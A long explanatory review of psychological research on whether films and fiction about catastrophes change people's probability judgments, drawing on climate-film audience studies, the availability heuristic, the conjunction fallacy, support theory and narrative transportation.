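# Does entertainment framing of catastrophic risk change how people judge its probability?

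## What is being judged, and how a change is measured

Entertainment framing means presenting a hazard through fiction, drama or humour instead of plain exposition. People first encounter many catastrophic risks this way. Most have watched an asteroid strike the Earth on screen without ever reading an estimate of how often that happens. Researchers in psychology and communication have studied whether entertainment framing changes what people believe about the hazard. Much of their work is about climate change, and a good part of that is about one Hollywood film, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which a new ice age arrives almost overnight.

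In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned cinemagoers in Norwich, England, before and after they saw that film. Viewers' concern about climate change rose, but their estimate of their chance of experiencing it in their own lifetime fell. Whether the film made the risk seem bigger or smaller therefore depends on which judgment is measured, since "the risk" covers several that can change independently.

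Entertainment framing can involve fiction, drama or humour, which need to be separated. *Fictional narratives for environmental sustainability communication* (Bilandzic and Kalch, 2021) defines fiction by events and characters that have no counterpart in the actual world, or at least do not claim to have one. Drama is a way of arranging events, with suspense, people to care about, a crisis and an ending, so a faithful re-enactment of a real reactor accident is dramatic without being fictional. Humour needs neither invention nor suspense, since a comedian can joke about a real pandemic using only true statements. These forms may well work in different directions. Drama could make a hazard easier to picture and so more believable, while knowing that a writer made something up, or that a speaker is joking, encourages discounting, which means giving a message less weight because it looks like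 fiction, exaggeration or a joke. Films often combine these forms. In *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British climate film, an actor in a ruined 2055 looks back at genuine documentary footage, so it is hard to tell from a study of its audience which part had the effect.

### Probability, severity and concern

A probability judgment is a person's estimate of how likely an event is, in numbers or words. A severity judgment is an estimate of how bad the event would be if it happened. Concern is how worried the person says they are.

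Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of a major flood in her city within fifty years, and that it would kill about 100 people. She then watches a disaster film. After seeing the flooded streets, she thinks a flood could kill 1,000 people, but she finds the plot far-fetched and lowers her estimate of the probability to 5%. Her expected death toll, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, has risen from 10 to 50. She can therefore worry more about a flood she thinks is half as likely without contradicting herself, so the Norwich pattern need not be a sign of confusion.

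Concern can also change without any such calculation. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, argued that rating a risk is a more intellectual exercise than worrying about it, and found the two only weakly correlated, even when both questions named the same hazard. This supports separating concern from probability only indirectly, because a rating of "risk" is not quite a probability judgment. However, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts, and found that worry depended largely on probability judgments and explained much of how strongly people wanted action. The link may be stronger for some hazards than for others. Either way, we cannot safely infer from a rise in concern that people judge the hazard to be more probable.

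Many surveys make this mistake easy by asking one general question, such as "how serious a risk is this?". Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, compared measures across several kinds of hazard and concluded that a single general question may well capture perceived severity and the emotions that go with it, but is unlikely to capture perceived probability. The woman with the flood would probably give a higher answer after the film. A researcher who asked only that question would report that the film raised perceived risk, and would miss that her estimate of the flood's probability had halved.

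It also matters whose risk the question is about. In *Risk perception and the media*, a review of the research, Wahlberg and Sjoberg (2000) concluded that people change their view of the risk to others more readily than their view of the risk to themselves, and that media are probably not a strong cause of either change. A film might change people's answers to only one of the questions "Will this happen?" and "Will this happen to me?"

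### Fair tests and the usual tests

To measure the effect of framing, a researcher should hold the facts constant and vary only how they are presented. Otherwise, a change in judgment might simply be a reasonable response to new information.

Researchers in political communication distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames. An equivalence frame presents logically the same content in another form, such as saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy instead of that one-third do not. An emphasis frame selects different content, such as the moral costs of homelessness instead of the economic ones. In *The End of Framing as We Know It*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) object that researchers use "framing" for both, which blurs the line between framing and ordinary persuasion. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten of the frames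 in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. An experiment by Spence and Pidgeon comes closer to equivalence framing. They took text on climate impacts from a 2007 report of the UN's climate panel and gave 161 participants versions that stressed gains or losses, and local or distant effects.

A disaster film differs from a scientific summary in its facts, length, pictures and music, and some of its claims are false. A fair test of entertainment framing would instead put the same claims about the same hazard into a story and an essay, or give everyone the same text and tell half of them it is fiction. Even then, the two versions may not match perfectly. Brugman notes that listeners can infer something about what a speaker thinks from the choice between two equivalent wordings, and they can surely do the same when a speaker chooses to joke about a hazard.

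Most film studies fall short of the fair test for a more basic reason, which is self-selection. Their viewers chose to attend, and people who choose to see a film already differ from those who don't. *Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) reports that 81.7% of respondents at Edinburgh screenings of *The Age of Stupid* were "very concerned" about climate change before the film began. Interest in or concern about the subject was a reason for coming for 77.6%, and 61.8% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigns on it. A blockbuster draws a different audience. In Norwich, only 5% of respondents came out of an interest in climate or environmental films, while about three-quarters came because they liked the trailer. The degree of self-selection therefore varies between films and has to be checked for each one.

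How much trouble it causes depends on the study's design. The weakest design compares viewers with non-viewers after the film's release. This is cheap and can be done with a large, representative sample in a national survey. But if viewers think a hazard is more likely than non-viewers do, the comparison alone cannot show whether the film persuaded them or whether people who already thought so were more likely to see it.

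In a matched comparison, the researcher tries to correct for this by pairing each viewer with a non-viewer of the same age, education and politics, and comparing within pairs. Matching removes only the differences the researcher measured, so others, such as a taste for alarming stories, remain. The most important thing to match on is the belief people held before the film, but if the survey asks about it only afterward, the answers may already reflect the film's effect, and matching on them will hide part of that effect.

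In a before-and-after design, the same people answer the same questions before and after the film. Each viewer is their own baseline, so a fixed difference between viewers and everyone else can't be mistaken for a change. Without a control group, though, a change may have causes other than the film. Filling in the first questionnaire may set people thinking. They may also guess what the researchers hope to hear, so the Norwich and Edinburgh teams named their universities but didn't mention their climate research centres. Some people also drop out. In Norwich, 404 people took part and 301 gave complete answers, while Howell had 241 respondents on the day and 162 at a follow-up 10 to 14 weeks later. Strictly, the findings apply only to the sort of people who buy a ticket.

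A scale can also miss an increase among people who have already chosen its highest rating, which is known as a ceiling effect. In Howell's study, the share of "very concerned" respondents went from 81.7% to 83.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This could be a ceiling effect, or the film may have done little. Howell anticipated this problem and also asked viewers directly whether their concern had increased. Just over half said "a lot". But the viewers were sympathetic to the film's aims, as Howell points out, and may have been inclined to give it credit. The scale probably understates the change, and the direct question probably overstates it.

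Random assignment is the strongest of the four designs. Chance decides who watches, so the groups are alike on average in everything, including their prior beliefs, and a difference afterwards is due to what they saw. Such experiments are rare in this field. Among the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow*, Bilandzic and Kalch single out one, from 2006, that assigned British undergraduates to the film, to scientific reading or to neither. The choice of comparison still matters, because comparing a film with no material mixes the effect of the story with the effect of hearing about the subject. Bilandzic and Kalch also describe a 2016 experiment by Cooper and Nisbet that used a better comparison. Participants saw either an episode of the crime series *CSI* about fracking or genetically modified organisms, or news or a documentary on the same topic. The facts still differed between versions, but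 every group learned about the hazard.

Studies use different answer scales, so comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the standardised effect, which is the change in the average answer divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. In Norwich, average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. The standard deviation beforehand was 0.91, so the effect was 0.19 / 0.91, or about +0.21. The average rating of lifetime likelihood fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.71, an effect of about −0.13. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Both changes were statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would seldom produce them in a sample of that size.

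Measuring a change in standard deviations can make a trivial shift look large when nearly everyone in an audience gives the same answer, because the standard deviation is then tiny. A standardised effect on an eight-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain" also can't be converted into percentage points, because a step on that scale has no fixed size in probability.

### When a story ought to change a probability

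Measuring a change does not say whether it is a mistake. For that one needs to know how a reasonable person would respond to the story, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a starting point:

odds after the story = odds before × P(story, if the hazard is real) / P(story, if it is not)

A hazard with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If writers would be just as likely to tell the story whether or not the hazard is real, the fraction equals 1 and the probability stays at 1%. If they are three times as likely to tell it when the hazard is real, perhaps because scientists' worries reach screenwriters, the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability rises to 3/102, or about 2.9%. Raising the probability to 50% would take a fraction of 99, however frightening the film is.

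Ten independent stories, each with a fraction of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the probability from 1% to over 99%. But stories are not independent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence remarked that science fiction draws largely on other science fiction. If nine of the ten films copied the first, someone who watched all ten should still put the probability near 2.9%.

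In a 2003 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, named the error of generalising from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction. The selection matters as much as the invention. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that would be no fun to watch, although it may be far more probable than heroes beating back an invasion. The same selection affects films about familiar hazards. Volcanologists who assessed 20 films, including *Dante's Peak* and *Pompeii*, found that they gave a distorted picture of how volcanoes behave, according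 to the University of Bristol's *Study reveals how realistic volcanic eruptions are on the silver screen*.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for such slants would not be enough, because a story has the wrong form for a forecast. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, whereas a novelist has to pick one outcome and describe it in detail. The audience then remembers that outcome and all its details under a short label such as "*The Matrix*".

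Yudkowsky also argues that a film can affect which scenarios people consider, even if nobody believes it. When a question has very many possible answers, most of the work is finding the few worth considering. He measures this work in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to single out one scenario, the first 98 narrow the field to a shortlist of four. Someone who opens a discussion of AI by asking whether it will be like *The Matrix* has put that scenario on the shortlist without doing any of this work. Yudkowsky observes that people did not hide in shelters on the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but that some argue as if the war had happened on another planet and were now a precedent.

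Fiction need not be given a weight of exactly zero. Yudkowsky recalls defending a claim about brain-computer interfaces by pointing out that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware, then realising that no such person existed. Vinge did choose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not reflect his honest forecast, and that choice deserves "an appropriate weight of evidence", which is given by the fraction in Bayes' rule.

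This seems right as an account of good reasoning, but it is much less secure as a prediction about audiences. Yudkowsky supports it with a handful of conversations and the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. That heuristic suggests films should raise probability judgments, but in Norwich the judgment about viewers' own lifetimes fell. Another commenter under the essay, writing about self-replicating machines that destroy civilisations, expected both effects. The commenter thought a vivid fictional example would inflate estimates of that particular danger, but also said listeners at a talk on the subject had taken it less seriously because it sounded like science fiction.

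*Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (Wei Dai, 2010), the main reply to Yudkowsky, accepts that fiction is poor evidence but argues that people also need hypotheses to consider. A perfect reasoner would already have thought of every possibility. People have not, and a novel can introduce a hypothesis that they had never considered and that deserves a non-negligible prior probability. A reader who goes from no opinion to 1% in this way is correcting an omission, not overreacting to a made-up event. One commenter objected that serious analysis ought to supply such hypotheses, since "what could happen?" is a better question than "what would make a good story?". Another answered that most people would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

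Dai and Yudkowsky agree that stories influence people mainly by changing which possibilities they consider, but disagree about how good that selection is. Dai's defence works best for hazards that an audience has never heard of. It does little for a film about climate change shown to people who have been reading about the subject for years. If the film changes their probability judgments, it must have given them true information, revealed something about what its makers know, or swayed them for no good reason.

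## Imagining an event makes it seem more likely

The availability heuristic is the usual explanation of how a film could sway viewers without informing them. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that when a probability is hard to judge, people estimate it by how easily examples come to mind. This works fairly well because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

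In one demonstration, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter, and people apparently took this to mean that words beginning with K are more common.

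### From a picture to a probability

An accidental nuclear war has never happened, so nobody can judge its probability by recalling examples. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that in such cases people make up scenarios that lead from the present to the event, and judge the event more likely when those scenarios come easily.

A film could make a catastrophe easier to imagine by showing how it unfolds from start to finish. Suppose a man watches a film in which a faulty computer starts a nuclear war, and later answers a survey question about how likely such a war is. He tries to think how one could start, and the film's sequence of events comes to mind at once. Because it came so easily, such a war seems more likely to him, and he gives a higher number than he would have without the film. He need not believe that the film was accurate, or even remember that he got the sequence from it.

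Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many people must have noticed an accidental nuclear war seeming more likely after watching a film that vividly showed one. They were appealing to their readers' experience and had no data. They also gave the example of people who pass an overturned car and temporarily feel that an accident is more likely, so even if they were right about the film, its effect might fade before viewers are surveyed.

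The evidence for the separate steps is better. People can sense how easily things will come to mind. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, participants had seven seconds to guess how many words they could build from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 sets of letters, the average guesses correlated 0.96 with the number of words people produced, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

People also seem to judge how common something is by how easy it feels to recall examples. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports an experiment with 28 undergraduates in which some believed an irrelevant feature of the setting was helping them recall examples, while others believed it was hindering them. Those who thought it helped gave the lowest frequency estimates, and those who thought it hindered gave the highest. They apparently discounted any ease or difficulty they could attribute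 to the setting.

A film is an obvious explanation for why a viewer can easily picture a catastrophe, and a viewer who notices this has a reason not to treat that ease as evidence that the catastrophe is likely. If viewers reason like those students, the availability heuristic should raise their probability judgments mainly when they have forgotten where the scenario came from or never considered it.

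*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on how imagining real events affects judgments about them. In the first, before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, so the effect was not very robust across closely related forecasts.

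Carroll also asked some participants to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal connections people invent. Carroll's result suggests that picturing the event may be enough. If so, a disaster film could make a disaster seem more likely without giving a convincing account of its causes.

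Imagining an event can also change what people expect for themselves. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes research by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, they came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who imagined enjoying a cable television service were later more likely to subscribe than those who had only received information about it. The cable result is weaker evidence about perceived probability, since imagining the service may simply have made people want it.

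In all these experiments the event was easy to picture. Sherman and colleagues found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease that was hard to picture judged themselves less likely to catch it. Merely thinking about an event is therefore not enough to make it seem more probable. If people try to picture it and fail, they may take the failure as a sign that it won't happen.

That complicates the fair test of a story against an essay. Suppose the subject is a gradual collapse of fisheries, which few people can visualise. If the story group judges the collapse more likely, the story may have raised its readers' estimates, or the essay may have lowered its readers' estimates because they tried to imagine the collapse and could not. Researchers would need a third group that reads nothing on the subject to tell which happened.

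Taking part in these experiments differs from watching a film. Participants followed instructions to imagine an event, while a film supplies the images and may also absorb viewers in a story, which could have effects of its own. The outcomes were also fairly ordinary. Carter and Ford both had a realistic chance of winning, and everyone knows that people get arrested. The experiments therefore don't show how far imagining an event can change people's judgment of its probability when they think it has a one-in-a-million chance.

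### Why a fuller story can seem likelier

Films do more than make an event easy to picture. They add causes, motives and consequences, and each addition makes the complete story less probable. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In April 1982, they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of certain events in 1983. Half the students estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown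 more than 1,000 people. The first event includes the second, so the second can't be more likely. But its average estimate was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for a flood from any cause. (Both are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few extreme answers.) Professional forecasters made the same kind of error on similar questions.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out a simpler explanation, that students misread "a flood" as "a flood without an earthquake". Readers might do this when a problem shows both statements side by side, but here each group saw only one.

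No student gave contradictory answers, though, so the result doesn't show which group was wrong. The detail may have led the students who read about the earthquake to estimate too high. Or the others may have estimated too low because they forgot that California is prone to earthquakes, in which case the longer description corrected an omission, much as Wei Dai thinks novels can. The effect was also modest. The answer scale had steps at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and the averages differed by well under the gap between 2% and 5%.

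This error can be larger for longer plots. A film about a laboratory virus might depend on five details. A worker catches the virus, boards a flight before falling ill and infects other passengers. Doctors at the destination then mistake the illness for flu, and the outbreak spreads to a third country. If each detail is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the first two together have a probability of 64%, and all five have a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A viewer who finds every step believable may well find the whole story believable too, even though it probably wouldn't happen.

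The 33% is the probability of this plot alone, so the probability of an outbreak by any route must be higher. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios misleads people here too, because an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps seems more probable than one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a disaster could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, its probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is higher than the 33% for the virus plot, yet a film about any one of those routes would seem far-fetched. People who judge probability by the most convincing story they can think of will overrate the plot, and they may also underrate the disaster.

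Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank four possible findings by probability. One was that he had killed an employee, and for half the students that finding included a motive, which was to prevent the employee from talking to the police. Only 23% of those given no motive ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those given one. The researchers found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people straight away. Good screenwriters look for such motives. A plot that its audience finds absurd does not meet these conditions, so there is no reason to expect it to raise anyone's estimate.

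The form of the question also makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Other students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 25% made the error. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counting people apparently makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. Detailed scenarios may therefore mislead respondents more when a survey asks for percentages than when it asks for counts.

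A description can raise a probability judgment even when it adds nothing to the event. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" means the same as "death in an accident", but people generally judge the longer version to be more probable. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such judgments, which they presented in *Support Theory* (1994). On their view, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain strength of evidence, or support, in a person's mind. If A and B are the only possibilities, then

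judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose someone gives the description "a pandemic that kills a million people this decade" 2 units of support and "no such pandemic" 8. The judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. Now a questionnaire splits the pandemic into one that starts in wild animals, one that escapes from a laboratory, one released on purpose and one with any other cause. The list reminds the person of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to the others. If support for the pandemic rises to 4 units, the judged probability becomes 4/12, or 33%.

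Conversely, describing ways to avoid a pandemic can make one seem less likely. If the questionnaire doesn't divide the pandemic into specific scenarios but lists ways the world might avoid one, such as an early vaccine, a successful quarantine or a virus that dies out, support for "no such pandemic" might rise from 8 units to 12. The judged probability of a pandemic then falls to 2/14, or about 14%. *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence for both effects.

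This gives a reason to expect some films to raise the judged probability of a catastrophe and others to lower it. Someone who has watched several films about nuclear war, each with a different cause, has in effect seen a list of causes. But a film in which the heroes prevent the war at the last minute also shows in detail how the world might avoid one, and the theory gives no reason to assume that the disaster will gain more support than the rescue.

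### Does media coverage distort what people believe?

If ease of recall drives probability judgments, people should overestimate the dangers they constantly see in the media. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the standard source for the claim that they do. In one experiment, 74 people in Oregon estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a guide, the researchers told them the true figure for either car accidents or electrocution.

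People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This was the larger of two patterns in the estimates, and it was unrelated to drama. Poisoning by vitamins killed about one American a year, but people who were given the number of car-accident deaths estimated 237. They estimated 2,138 deaths from diabetes, when the true number was 38,950. After allowing for this pattern, the researchers found that people tended to give higher estimates for sensational causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, than for quiet causes of similar frequency, such as asthma and diabetes. Homicide was overestimated only in this relative sense. The two groups' average estimates for it were 8,441 and 3,691, both well below the true figure of 18,860.

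Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 issues of the local newspaper to see whether the press was responsible. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Participants also tended to give causes that the paper reported often higher estimates than their true frequency warranted. In another experiment, the researchers warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments and asked them to guard against it. The warning did not make their answers more accurate.

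An annual death toll from a rare cause is not the same as the probability of a single event, but people may tend to overestimate both when they are small. If so, they will give high figures for rare disasters in surveys whether or not they have seen such disasters in films, and a high figure is not evidence that films inflated it.

The claim about drama has held up less well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, notes that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes of death differed, and that later writers relied almost entirely on this one study. Pachur searched 816 articles for replications and found two that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes. One had 45 participants in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland. Pachur then ranked the causes by actual frequency, by media coverage and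 by people's estimates, and checked whether dramatic causes ranked higher in coverage or in estimates than in actual frequency.

The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people ranked these causes too high only in the American data from 1978. The German and Swiss data provided moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. The combined results were about seven times as probable if people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes alike as if they misjudge them differently. The Swiss participants had counted deaths they remembered from films and novels as well as from the news, so the test included entertainment.

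People's estimates in all three countries were, however, predicted by how many people they personally knew, or knew of, who had died from each cause. Pachur concludes that people give more weight to examples from a source they consider informative, rather than relying on whatever comes to mind. This agrees with the experiment in which students allowed for help from the setting. If media coverage was never the main cause of the errors, that may also explain why the 1978 warning had no effect.

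Pachur's result is a serious problem for the simple view that more coverage raises people's estimates. But the three samples were small, with 45 to 85 people each, and comparing ranks misses any distortion that leaves the order unchanged. Pachur also limits the conclusion to judgments of frequency and accepts that media may still affect how worried people are.

People can check their impression of heart disease against their own relatives and colleagues, but almost nobody knows a victim of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Without personal examples, people might rely on films, or they might conclude that such an event won't happen because nobody they know has suffered one. We cannot tell which from Pachur's data, because all the causes of death on the list were familiar and had yearly statistics.

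Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, went beyond correlations by trying to change what people recalled. The experiment also varied emotion, because vivid examples usually evoke feelings, and either the examples or the feelings could affect people's judgments. The participants were 143 Americans, who judged 11 causes of death. For each cause, they were randomly assigned to think of either two or eight people in their social circle who had died from it, and to see or not see a disturbing photograph, such as one of a car crash. They then estimated the number of deaths a year in the United States and said how much public money should be spent to save one person from dying that way.

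Asking people to recall eight deaths led to higher estimates and larger sums than asking them to recall two, regardless of how the photographs affected their feelings. Efendić concludes that recall influenced judgments of risk more strongly, although it appears from the data to work partly by changing how people feel.

The result is hard to explain by ease of recall. Efendić describes an earlier experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991) in which people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, presumably because twelve were hard to find. Eight deaths should likewise be harder to recall than two and lead to lower estimates. They led to higher estimates instead, which suggests that the number of examples can matter more than the effort of recalling them.

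But the participants may not have been relying on examples. In about 63% of cases, they could not think of anyone who had died from the cause in question. In those cases, being asked for eight names may have led them to think such deaths are common, and Efendić did intend the number as a hint of how many cases might be available. The comparison with emotion is also uneven, because the photographs lowered people's average rating of how they felt only from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). A stronger emotional treatment might have had more effect.

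Efendić's figures also show that people can be badly wrong about a danger whether or not it is dramatic. The median estimate for homicide was 145,000 deaths a year, over seven times the official 19,362. Crime dramas could explain that error, but people overestimated deaths from complications of medical and surgical care by a larger factor, though these get far less screen time than murder. The median estimate was 75,000, over 23 times the official 3,203.

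None of these studies tested the effect of encountering the same danger repeatedly, as people who like disaster films do. In *Inverted U-shaped model*, Lu, Xie and Liu (2015) asked 138 students in Beijing to read 60 short social media messages. The number of messages reporting that an energy drink contained illegal additives varied between groups. The students then rated the likelihood of harm, its seriousness and their own worry from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

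| Times the report appeared | Average perceived risk (0–100) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55.1 |
| 9 | 68.8 |
| 15 | 67.7 |
| 21 | 67.1 |
| 30 | 51.7 |

The availability heuristic would predict the rise from 3 to 9 repetitions but not the fall at 30, since 30 repetitions can hardly have made the report harder to remember than 3 did. Lu and colleagues suggest that familiarity dulls people's reactions, and that readers begin to suspect someone is trying to persuade them. They tested neither idea, but suspicion would have been natural at 30 repetitions, when the same warning made up half of everything the students read.

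Because the researchers combined the three ratings, it is uncertain how much of the curve reflects a change in judged likelihood. People who gave a high rating on one question tended to do so on the others, so judged likelihood probably rose and fell too, though perhaps by less than worry did. We also can't assume the same turning point for films, which people see months apart and which tell different stories about the same hazard. A tenth asteroid film might still make an impact seem more likely to a viewer, or it might make impacts seem like something that happens only in films.

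## Absorption in a story and belief in what it says

Lu and colleagues suspected that the Beijing students stopped trusting the energy drink warnings once they sensed that someone was trying to persuade them. A viewer caught up in a film may be less likely to react that way. Psychologists call this absorption "narrative transportation", and many believe it is how stories persuade. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define it as an experience in which a person's attention, emotions and mental images all focus on the story's events.

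The term "transportation" comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with some of life at home and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000) built a theory of persuasion on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. Someone weighing an argument checks it against what they already know, but an absorbed reader has temporarily lost touch with some of that knowledge and is reluctant to interrupt the story to use the rest. Green and Brock also drew on Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it, so a reader who never makes that effort keeps the belief.

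Suppose a man watches a thriller in which a virologist warns that a new virus will reach every continent within 48 hours. If he had read this in a leaflet, he might have remembered that even flu takes longer than that. In the cinema, he is wondering whether the virologist's daughter will get out of the city, so he doesn't examine the claim and therefore doesn't reject it.

However, absorption varies during a story and doesn't stop people from thinking. Green and Appel describe research in which viewers' attention rose and fell during a film, peaking at suspenseful moments. In another study, the more absorbed viewers also thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel expect people to become critical and lose their absorption when a story contradicts their own experience. Few viewers have experience of a pandemic thriller's subject that could interrupt their absorption in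 this way.

Green and Brock's questionnaire has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7 after reading a story, so totals run from 15 to 105. Eleven statements suit any story, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things. For films, researchers replace "reading" with "watching". To check the questionnaire, Green and Brock rewrote a story about a murder so that the victim instead gets the giggles at a clown blowing bubbles. The average score was 62.3 for this version and 73.9 for the original.

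### A murder at the mall

In the original story, adapted from a non-fiction bestseller, a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death in a shopping mall. A reader might conclude that such attacks are common, although nothing in the story says so. In three experiments with 97, 69 and 274 students, Green and Brock asked readers how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, with options from every ten minutes to every month. They also asked how likely a stabbing death was at an Ohio mall, with options from once every 50 years to once a week. These questions come close to measuring probability judgments, which is unusual in research on stories.

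Students with above-median absorption gave higher answers than the rest. The standardised differences were about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.31, although the difference in the smallest experiment could have been due to chance. In that experiment, the students also went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed students circled about 4 passages on average, compared with about 10.5 for the less absorbed.

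This is consistent with absorption reducing counter-arguing, but the students did the circling after finishing the story and answering the questions. Some may have failed to become absorbed because they found the story implausible from the start.

The result for violence has the same weakness. Green and Brock measured how absorbed each student was, so they could not be sure that absorption came first. A woman who already thinks malls are dangerous may find the story gripping because it fits her fears, and she would then score high on both measures even if the story had not changed her mind. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students reading a different story, found that the more absorbed readers also rated the story as more realistic, but either could have caused the other. The questionnaire adds to the problem because one of its statements is that the events are relevant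 to the reader's everyday life. Anyone who thinks stabbings are common has a reason to agree with that before reading the story.

Green and Brock tried to rule this out by asking 50 students for their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not significantly predict absorption. But in a group of 50, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one. They also found students who were more absorbed changed their beliefs more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. They reported no such result for the likelihood of violence.

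A better approach is to vary absorption through random assignment. Green and Brock told some students to look for words that a nine-year-old would not understand, and others simply to read with attention. The instructions barely affected absorption in the murder story, since some students got caught up in it and forgot about the words. A fourth experiment used a quieter story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who refuse to kill each other for food. The students looking for difficult words were less absorbed, scoring 59.0 on average against 63.8 for the others. They also agreed less with the story's message about loyalty, by about a third of a standard deviation.

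Prior agreement can't explain that difference, because the students who looked for words were chosen at random. Distraction might explain it, since they remembered the story slightly less well. The difference in belief was also no longer significant once Green and Brock controlled for memory test scores. But memory for the story was not significantly related to belief, so distraction is probably not the whole explanation.

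Absorption therefore probably helps a story persuade. But the experiment that successfully manipulated absorption measured readers' views on loyalty, and the experiments on stabbings did not manage to manipulate it. The stabbing experiments also had no comparison group that read something else, so the higher answers from absorbed readers don't establish that the murder story raised anyone's estimate.

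### What a fiction label does

If audiences discount fiction, the same text should persuade them less when they believe someone made it up. Green and Brock tested this by telling some students that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream.

The label made no reliable difference to absorption or to beliefs, including beliefs about how common stabbings are. Forgetting the label does not seem to explain this. About a third of the students in the first and third experiments could not correctly say afterwards which kind of story they had read. But in the fourth experiment, students had to confirm the label before they began, and although nearly all of them remembered it, it still had no effect on their beliefs. Among students in the first experiment who remembered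 the label, readers of the "fiction" thought violence more likely than readers of the "news" did, which is the opposite of what would happen if readers discounted fiction, but that difference did not recur.

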